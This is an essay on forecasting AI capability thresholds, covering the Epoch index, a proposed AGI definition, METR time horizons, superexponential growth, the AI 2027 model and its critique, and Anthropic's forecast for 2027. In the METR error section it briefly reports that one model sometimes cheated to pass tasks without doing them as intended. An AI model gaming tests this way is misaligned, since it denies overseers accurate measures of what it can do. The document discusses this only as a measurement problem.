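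The estimate dates from 2023 and is now out of date. As of late 2026, the step about algorithms looks easier because AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them. The step about chips and power also looks easier because those companies spend far more on data centres. The step about learning has changed unevenly. Developers can train AI on many copies of a programming or mathematical task at once, because a computer can check the answers, but this helps less with work such as teaching children to swim, where the feedback comes from the physical world. The need for cheap robots is still an obstacle to the outcome Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined, but not to AGI that works only on a computer.

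A forecast that AI will be in a certain band on a certain date requires only that AI has crossed the lower threshold and has not yet crossed the upper one. In the earlier example, the chance of having crossed the lower threshold was 60%. That figure already accounts for the possibility that algorithms don't improve, chips become unavailable or a war intervenes, so multiplying by the odds of each would count the same doubts twice.

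## Whether a level of AI capability can be located exactly

Some thresholds in AI forecasts can be dated exactly, but others may be crossed gradually. "An AI scores 90% on this exam" will have a date once someone runs the exam. "AI becomes as capable as an expert" may describe a change that takes years, and nobody could name the day it happened, just as nobody could name the day a runner became fit enough to finish a marathon. If so, nobody can give the odds of it happening in a particular month until someone defines what would count.

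### The argument that AI has no IQ

According to an argument that circulated online in 2023, AI capability has no predictable thresholds. It starts from people's habit of drawing graphs with "capability" on one axis and disputing whether AI has reached the level of a dog or a junior programmer, as though AI had an IQ that rose from year to year. Few of them would defend that idea if asked, but any plan to act "when AI reaches level X" relies on it.

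The argument's first premise is that locating a level of capability requires a test, and there is no agreed test. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare AI systems, each measure progress on the problems their designers chose. Exams written for people don't solve this, because they assume that abilities go together as they do in humans. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can also follow simple instructions, but the AI systems that passed it in 2023 often couldn't.

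People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. An IQ score can be used to estimate skills the test left out only because g exists. The next premise is that nobody has established such a factor for AI, and that AI has acquired its abilities in an order nobody expected. Machines mastered chess, once thought to be among the highest forms of human reasoning, decades before they could hold a conversation, and later they wrote fluent essays while miscounting the letters in a word.

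Finally, developers can extend an AI system's abilities after training with further tuning, software tools and access to outside information, so even a perfect test would locate the capability level of only one set-up on one day. If all this is right, "the level at which AI becomes dangerous" is not a point on any scale.

The premise about correlation is the weakest. An unexpected order of abilities shows that AI does not develop as children do, but abilities could still rise and fall together from one AI model to the next. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor at law, mathematics and programming at once, which is evidence for a common factor. Some replies cited studies that found such a factor in language models. Others warned that several of the models in those studies were variants of one another, which would exaggerate the correlation.

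### What the Epoch index combines

The research group Epoch AI has since built the Epoch Capabilities Index on the assumption that such a factor exists. Epoch AI says the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and helped write it.

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. But some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a harder one, and their results show how much harder the second is. The index links dozens of benchmarks in this way, using the formula

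expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings, and a computer searched for the values of C, D and α that fitted them best. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which also gives a 90% interval for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

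A single number explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounted for 71%. These figures measure the fit to scores that went into the index, which is an easier test than predicting new ones. The errors also follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involved images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

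Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 whose mathematics is typical of a model scoring 160. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the pace of progress works out at roughly 15 points a year on the current scale, so the five-point gap changes the date a threshold is reached by only about four months. The difference in dates becomes much larger when the threshold is a human level, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and no single order of difficulty suits both.

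The index can also be used to measure how gradually AI crosses a threshold. By Epoch AI's figures, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of general capability. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same rise takes about 35 points. If AI gained 15 points a year, the rise would take about ten months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML. A pass mark of 50% gives each benchmark an exact crossing date, but the AI's capability doesn't jump on that date.

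### Whether the scale has equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that AI abilities correlate and that the index usually ranks models correctly, but denies that its steps are equal. Under the formula, a model that scores 50% on a benchmark is one unit above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is three units above the 27% model. Those distances depend on the shape of the curve Epoch AI chose. Other curves could fit the data about as well but would space the models differently. If each benchmark's curve had its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

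He adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks separate them more sharply than older ones did, the index could rise faster without any change in the real pace of progress. He makes an apt comparison with human tests, where scoring 6 out of 10 when another pupil scores 4 suggests that a pupil is better at mathematics, but not that she is 50% better.

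This criticism weakens the narrow-band objection more than the forecasts it is aimed at. To date the crossing of a threshold, a forecaster only has to judge whether AI is above or below it. Stretching the scale does not change that judgement, just as renumbering a thermometer does not change when water freezes. But calling a band of capability thin is a claim about the distance between two thresholds, and if Lewis is right, that distance depends partly on a choice of curve. Measuring the band in time, as the earlier formulas did, avoids the problem.

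### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A Definition of AGI*, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of human abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of cognitive testing. They divide the list into ten domains worth ten points each, and an AI that scores 100 points is AGI.

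| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, and the total rose by 30 points. A straight line through the totals would reach 100 in early 2029, but three of the domains did not improve, and two of the seven that did are already at the maximum of ten points. If the other five also reached ten while the three stayed where they were, the total would be only 77. The trend in the total can't be used to predict whether the missing points will come quickly, as they might if someone found a way for models to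 keep learning after training, or take decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with 90 points and none for storing memories would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. They also describe how developers work around a weakness, for instance by giving a model a very long text to read each time because it can't remember what it read before. Such workarounds can make an AI look more general than it is.

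Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, the comparison would favour scoring an AI by its lowest domain instead of by the sum. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would mean no progress between them. Other weightings would give other scores, and they allow that some would be reasonable. The methods all agree only at 100, where every domain has full marks. The choice of weights therefore affects when an AI counts as "90% of the way to AGI", but not when it meets their definition of AGI.

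Even the date when an AI reached 100 would depend partly on the graders. The definition describes tasks for people to judge rather than an automatic test, so two careful examiners could disagree about whether an AI had earned the last points. It also leaves out physical skills and the specialist know-how of particular jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to design a pandemic pathogen, or to carry out AI research with no human help, could arrive before or after AGI.

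### How the wording moves the date

Small changes in definition can move a forecast by years. Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the first question, with about 1,800 people taking part, and October 2032 for the second, with about 1,900.

For the earlier date, a single system has to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. For the later one, it has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, pass exams in many subjects, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. A journalist could describe either question as "when will we have general AI?", although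 the dates are four years apart. Part of that gap is due to the model car task, which requires robotics.

Named tests make it possible to settle these questions, but the answer then depends on whether somebody runs the tests. An AI that could pass every test would not count until someone had shown a single system passing them all.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would become fully automatable. The researchers gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap, because both questions told researchers to ignore it and consider only what was feasible. The researchers may have pictured easier work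 when they read "tasks" than when they thought of surgeons or lawyers.

The answers also changed a lot from the previous year's edition, in which the dates were 2060 and 2164. Both surveys are outdated as forecasts because they predate most of the systems in use today, but the 69-year gap in the later edition still shows why two dates shouldn't be compared without comparing the questions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

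METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability in hours and avoids the word "expert". Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

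If h is the time horizon and t the length of a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

where α again sets the steepness. Take α = 1 for simplicity. A model with a horizon of 16 hours then succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. When AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the figure therefore does not mean that the model could be trusted with any task shorter than that, or that it worked for that long.

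The same curve shows how gradually AI acquires an ability. As the horizon grows from 4 hours to 64, the chance of success at a 16-hour task rises from 20% to 80%. That takes four doublings, or sixteen months if the horizon doubles every four months. One could reasonably say that AI became able to do two days' work at any point in those sixteen months. Specifying a success rate, such as 50% or 80%, picks out one moment, but the choice of rate is a convention.

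### How large the errors are

Measurement also adds error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, which left little to show where its ability ended.

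For Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure for a different reason. It sometimes cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. The estimate is lower if they count as failures than if they count as successes. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly.

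These ranges translate into uncertainty about dates. The last column of the table assumes that horizons double every four months.

| Model | Lowest and highest figures | Doublings between them | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 and 66 hours | 3.7 | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 and 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 and over 270 hours | over 4.6 | over 18 months |

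A forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour horizon in a certain quarter could therefore be impossible to check from any one of these models. A trend through many models is more precise because random errors partly cancel out. Errors from how cheating is scored don't cancel in the same way, because one rule applies to every model and matters most for those that cheat most. METR also warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases, so the first model to cross a threshold could go unmeasured.

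The number of hours METR assigns to a model also depends on which people it timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that this group was small and unrepresentative. Lewis mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks taken from their own code. A tenfold change equals 3.3 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. When Ho and colleagues used their index to predict METR's horizons, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the two measures largely agree about which models are better.

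Equal multiples of time may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The ratio between two horizons is therefore not enough to estimate how long AI will stay between them.

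METR has since extended its tests. The title of its November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should help to measure the strongest models, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to do them, and an error in that estimate shifts the time horizon.

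Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are much shorter than those on benchmarks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data come from companies describing their own work, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. Still, a forecaster who says "AI will do week-long tasks by 2028" should specify which tasks, because the dates for benchmark problems and for a company's ordinary work could be years apart.

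### Which thresholds can have a date

A threshold has an exact date if someone specifies the test, the pass mark, the tools the AI may use and how cheating is treated. "A publicly released model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on METR's suite, with cheating counted as failure" comes close to meeting that standard. But an AI could pass and still be unable to do what made the threshold interesting. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models on material very similar to a test. Even a legitimate pass on software tasks may reveal little about judgement, as the useless test designs suggest.

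"As capable as an expert" is closer to what people care about, but it doesn't specify which expert, at what work or how reliably. That vagueness lowers the chance that any narrow window contains the right date. Suppose that, for a fixed definition, a forecaster's uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of one year. The best six-month window then has about a 20% chance of containing it. If two definitions are equally reasonable and their dates lie four years apart, as Metaculus's roughly do, no six-month window has more than about a 10% chance of containing the date the reader means. Choosing one definition would bring the best window back to about 20%, even if the forecaster learned nothing new about AI.

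A capability band has two such edges, and they can overlap. Suppose AI reaches the standard of ordinary office workers at different times in 2030, depending on the kind of work, and passes the best experts at different times between July 2030 and June 2031. In autumn 2030 it could already be better than the best experts at programming but still worse than an ordinary worker at managing a project. There would be no single answer to whether AI was in the office-work band that autumn. Scott Alexander's median estimate of the gap between his two thresholds is four years, which is long enough that a year of blur at each end would still leave a period clearly inside the band. Nobody can put odds on a forecast that AI will spend six months in the band until the thresholds are sharper.

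## How uneven progress changes the odds

If progress were steady, AI would pass through every band of capability and spend longer in the wider ones. But progress may be uneven, and AI could jump over a band, cross it quickly because progress is accelerating, or stay in it for years because progress has stalled. Even if both thresholds are sharp, the odds of finding AI between them depend on which of these happens.

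### Jumping over a band

Developers release models one at a time, so the best public AI improves in steps and can skip a band of capability, much as a frog hopping along a road painted in stripes one metre wide can skip a stripe. If the frog's hops average 1.6 metres, it lands about 1,000 times in 1,600 stripes, or about 0.6 times per stripe, so it must miss many of them.

Blackwell's renewal theorem gives the general rule that, far from the start, the expected number of landings in a stripe is very close to the stripe's width divided by the average hop. The rule holds when all the hops go forward and their lengths vary independently around the same average, without all being multiples of one fixed length.

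Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough size for each step in AI progress. The record score rose from 125.8 points for GPT-4 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in 22 steps, averaging 1.6 points each. A band one point wide should therefore contain about 0.6 record-setting models on average, and a band ten points wide about six.

Real steps vary in size, so a run of small ones can put several records in one band while a large one leaves others empty. An average of 0.6 landings per one-point band can therefore mean less than a 60% chance of a landing. If every step were longer than a point, no one-point band could contain two records, and AI would skip 38% of them. If short steps are common and long ones rare, as in an exponential distribution, AI would skip about 54%. It would skip only about 0.2% of ten-point bands, so jumps of this size matter only when the band is very thin.

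Jumps make it less certain that AI will pass through a narrow band, but they need not make it less likely to be there on a randomly chosen date. At 15 points a year, a smooth climb would cross a one-point band in about 24 days. With steps of 1.6 points, the same pace produces a new record every 39 days on average. A record then lands in the band 0.62 times on average and stands for 39 days, which again comes to about 24 days in the band. The average stays the same because AI skips some bands but stays in others for more than a month.

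This calculation assumes that the wait for the next record doesn't depend on the last record's score. Competing companies may break that assumption by releasing models within weeks of each other and then nothing for months. The index is also too imprecise for one-point bands, because a one-point error can put a model in the wrong band or make it look like a record when it isn't. And a company could have had a model in a band that is empty in the public record, but decided not to release it.

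A single benchmark can move much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, put the best AI score at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. At 15 points a year, the general index would have risen by only about seven points in that time. Someone trying to observe AI in a band of 10% to 25% on ARC-AGI-3 would have had only a few weeks or months to do so.

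Time horizons, the task lengths that METR uses to measure AI, have also jumped. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the previous record holder, measured about 12 hours. That more than doubled the record, and one more doubling would reach the median forecast for the end of the year. The forecaster did not take the 12 hours literally, and METR's interval was very wide, so part of the jump may have been measurement error.

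### When each doubling takes less time

In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a time D and each later one takes a fraction r less than its predecessor. The second then takes D(1 − r), the third takes D(1 − r)², and the total for n doublings is

D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take D/r in total. METR's shortest published doubling time is 89 days. If D is 89 days and r is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 890 days, the time ten doublings would take at a steady pace. If r is 5%, it becomes infinite after 1,780 days.

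The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Steady pace | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,000 hours | 623 days | 537 days | 464 days |
| 10 | 16,000 hours | 890 days | 714 days | 580 days |
| 20 | 17 million hours | 1,780 days | 1,142 days | 782 days |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 1,780 days | 890 days |

When progress accelerates, AI reaches the high thresholds closer together in time. One person would need about eight years to do 16,000 hours of work and more than 8,000 years to do 17 million. At a steady pace, AI takes 890 days to get from a 16,000-hour horizon to a 17-million-hour one, but if r is 10% it takes about 200. People who disagree widely about how capable an AI must be to transform the world could therefore still agree about the year. But they would also have to agree about r, because lowering it from 10% to 5% delays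 the twentieth doubling by almost a year.

If progress accelerates like this, only one unusual thing has to happen for AI to cross several high thresholds within a few months, rather than a separate coincidence for each threshold. A forecast that AI will spend years between two of those thresholds becomes much harder to defend.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the models behind it estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model started from the time horizon at 80% success, then about 15 minutes, and projected its growth until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each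 doubling took 10% less time than the last. The first doubling took about four and a half months.

The model's two main forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. One chose a month and a half of work and the other ten years, about 80 times as long. At a steady pace, those thresholds would be 28 months apart. With r at 10% under the formula, they would be less than eight months apart, even before allowing for AI that speeds up research.

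In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model. One objection was that D/r does not depend on the starting horizon. With the model's figures, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. Another reader had run the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved from 2027 to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

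The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that if doublings get faster as AI improves, a less capable AI should also start with a slower doubling time. By the formula, an AI ten doublings below 15 minutes would need about 13 months for its next doubling instead of four and a half, and its horizon would take 129 months to become infinite. This answers the objection in principle, although the published model did not include this adjustment. The predicted date still depends heavily on D, which is hard to measure, and on r, which the forecasters chose largely by judgement.

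The critic also showed that the data did little to settle the shape of the curve. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's measurements almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The reply accepted and praised this part of the critique. METR had found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity on a definite date. That is evidence against strong acceleration in the past, but milder acceleration was hard to rule out with so few models.

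The code also contained a clear mistake. The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between those points, the code gave a speed of 3.1. When the critic extended the same rule back to 2022, it gave about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. The forecasters had meant to interpolate only the amount by which the speed exceeded 1. That method gives a speed of 1.9 at the halfway point and never falls below 1.

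Correcting this mistake alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. After all the corrections and a few of the forecasters' own improvements, one forecaster's median from this model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The physicist had called the model bad, while its makers thought a 30% chance was still high enough to matter. Both positions are defensible, but a median that can move by 27 months when people check the code is weak evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive in any particular half-year.

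### Whether horizons should accelerate

The reply still defended superexponential growth and said that the 45% weight on it had been too low. Its main argument relies on the fact that METR measures tasks by how long they take people. If an AI were better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate would not fall to 80% at any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so if developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing and research, the doublings must at some point start to get easier.

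The critic doubted the first step. METR scores an AI on whether it completes the task, not whether it does better than a person. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so a superhuman AI might have an enormous but finite horizon. This concession was already in the original write-up of the model.

In response, the AI Futures Project imagined human programmers working 100 times faster. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of completing some very long task. A faster one could make 100 attempts in the same time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The faster programmer's success rate would then stay above 80% on tasks of any length, as long as a single attempt has at least a 2% chance of success.

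This works only if the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell which one has succeeded. Both conditions are plausible for code that either runs or doesn't. They are less plausible for a year of research, where all 100 attempts might share the same mistaken idea and nobody could be sure which result was right.

The second argument is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning, division of work and error correction. These skills apply to many kinds of long task, so improving them should lengthen the horizon a great deal. The critic thought long tasks might be harder for AI to learn, because people have written many more tutorials and worked examples for short ones.

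Even if both arguments are sound, they don't show when the acceleration will begin. The forecaster who made them expected the acceleration to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and thought the model's curve accelerated too much at shorter ones. Someone could accept that horizons will eventually become infinite and still expect them to double at a steady pace from 16 hours to 100.

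The reply also measured each doubling by the "effective compute" it takes, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Growth that speeds up by this measure may not speed up in calendar time. Each doubling could need 10% less effective compute than the last and still take just as long if the supply grew 10% more slowly each time.

### When progress stalls

If progress plateaus, AI stays longer in whichever band it has reached. METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown in measured horizons, so it does not fit a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens. It adds that small differences early in such a curve can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. One of the physicist's illustrative curves flattened at an 80% horizon of ten hours, a figure the critic called arbitrary. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at only about an hour, which does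 not rule out such a ceiling.

Progress may slow because of how companies divide their computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives the training 50 times as much computing, even if the total budget stays the same. After that, raising the share can at most double the amount, and any further growth requires a larger budget. If this argument is right, doubling times will lengthen, but progress will continue.

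Limits on budgets and hardware can also slow progress. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters expected a slowdown around 2029, because investment and the number of human researchers could not keep growing at their recent rates. Companies can buy chips only as fast as factories make them, and new factories and power supplies take years to build. Another critic of the *AI 2027* model complained that its trends left out such shortages, so AI in the model kept accelerating research no matter how few chips it had for experiments.

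Data could also become scarce, particularly for tasks that computers cannot mark. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A developer can collect thousands of results from ten-minute programming tasks in the time it takes to learn whether one research direction was worthwhile. AI might therefore keep improving at tasks with checkable answers while stalling at work that requires judgement.

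A recent review gives mild support to the expectation that AI progress will not halt soon. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, where models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. The review also covered only one company, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

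A possible stall can change the odds even if it is unlikely to happen in the band. Suppose horizons double every four months, and there is a 50% chance that progress will stop for five years somewhere in the next ten doublings, with every point equally likely. A band one doubling wide has only a 5% chance of containing the stall. But 5% of five years is three months, so the average stay in the band rises from four months to seven.

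A critic who thinks progress is unlikely to stall in that band is therefore right, but must still account for a possible stall when estimating how long AI will be there. A worldwide chip shortage in 2029 would stall AI at whatever level it had reached, so it would give no reason to expect a stall in one band over another. A forecaster who expects AI to stop at one level needs a cause connected with that level. For instance, if developers could check success automatically only on tasks shorter than a week, a stall near one week would be more likely than a stall near one year.

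### From two working days to a working year

Suppose we want to know how long AI will take to go from a horizon of 16 hours (two working days) to one of 2,000 hours (about a working year). This is arithmetic rather than a forecast, since it assumes that a trend in test results will continue far beyond the tasks used to measure it. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes just under seven doublings, since seven would multiply it by 128.

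The time seven doublings take depends on which part of the past we extend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, they would take about 3.7, 2.5 or 1.7 years. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so the 2.5 years could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.1.

The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview came with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. AI would need 7.9 doublings to reach 2,000 hours (one working year) from the bottom of that interval and 5.2 from the top. We might also set the threshold higher, at three working years (6,000 hours), which would add about 1.6 doublings.

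| Doubling time | 16 to 2,000 hours | Same, starting from 55 or 8.5 hours | 16 to 6,000 hours | Same, starting from 55 or 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 1.3 to 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 to 2.3 years |
| 131 days | 2.5 years | 1.9 to 2.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 to 3.4 years |
| 196 days | 3.7 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years | 4.6 years | 3.6 to 5.1 years |

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. If we count from then, the dates in the first column of results run from early 2028 to early 2030, and those in the whole table from August 2027 to June 2031. The doubling time makes the largest difference. Lengthening it from 89 to 196 days adds at least a year and a half, while tripling the required horizon adds five to ten months.

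Newer evidence does not narrow the choice much. Newsroom America describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which would take AI from 16 to 2,000 hours in about 2.3 years. It reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Later that month, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. That would shift the starting point by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to eight months at METR's doubling times. The doubling time might also be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not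 test whether it had.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much a single horizon estimate can depend on the data and assumptions used. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it could fall more steeply. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Most of the other reasonable changes also lowered the horizons of recent models, which suggests that 16 hours may be slightly high as a starting estimate.

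The next seven doublings may also take longer than the 89-day figure suggests. In 2024 and early 2025 the best models crossed the easy stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, which probably shortened the doubling time measured since 2024. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 about nine months later, doubling roughly every 113 days. That comparison uses only two models, both with wide intervals, but it supports a doubling time between METR's two shorter estimates.

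The answer would change again if progress sped up or gradually slowed. Starting from a doubling time of 89 days, AI would reach 2,000 hours in 1.3 years if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and in 2.3 years if each took 10% more. A complete stall could delay it indefinitely. No one has measured AI on tasks that take a year. When METR examined its modelling choices in March 2026, its longest task took less than 30 hours, and most of its tasks had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest that horizons on ordinary work were growing more slowly.

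The exercise can still be used to test a narrow forecast. Suppose the trend continues and AI is equally likely to reach 2,000 hours at any time in the three years or so covered by the table's second column of results. The chance that it does so in any particular half-year is then about 17%. AI would cross the band from 2,000 to 6,000 hours in five months at the fastest doubling time and ten at the slowest. If the crossing takes seven months on average, the chance that AI is in that band on a given date in the middle of the period is about 20%. If faster progress cut the crossing to two months and the arrival date were just as uncertain, the chance would be about 6%.

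## Forecasts that name a year

In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent the White House's science office its recommendations for a national AI plan, writing, "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to turn that forecast into a claim that could be proved wrong. Its author knew of no other AI company with an official date.

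### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic described AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that the AI would use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

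Redwood Research inferred that such AI could do virtually all the work of improving AI, the remote part of scientific research at almost any one company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

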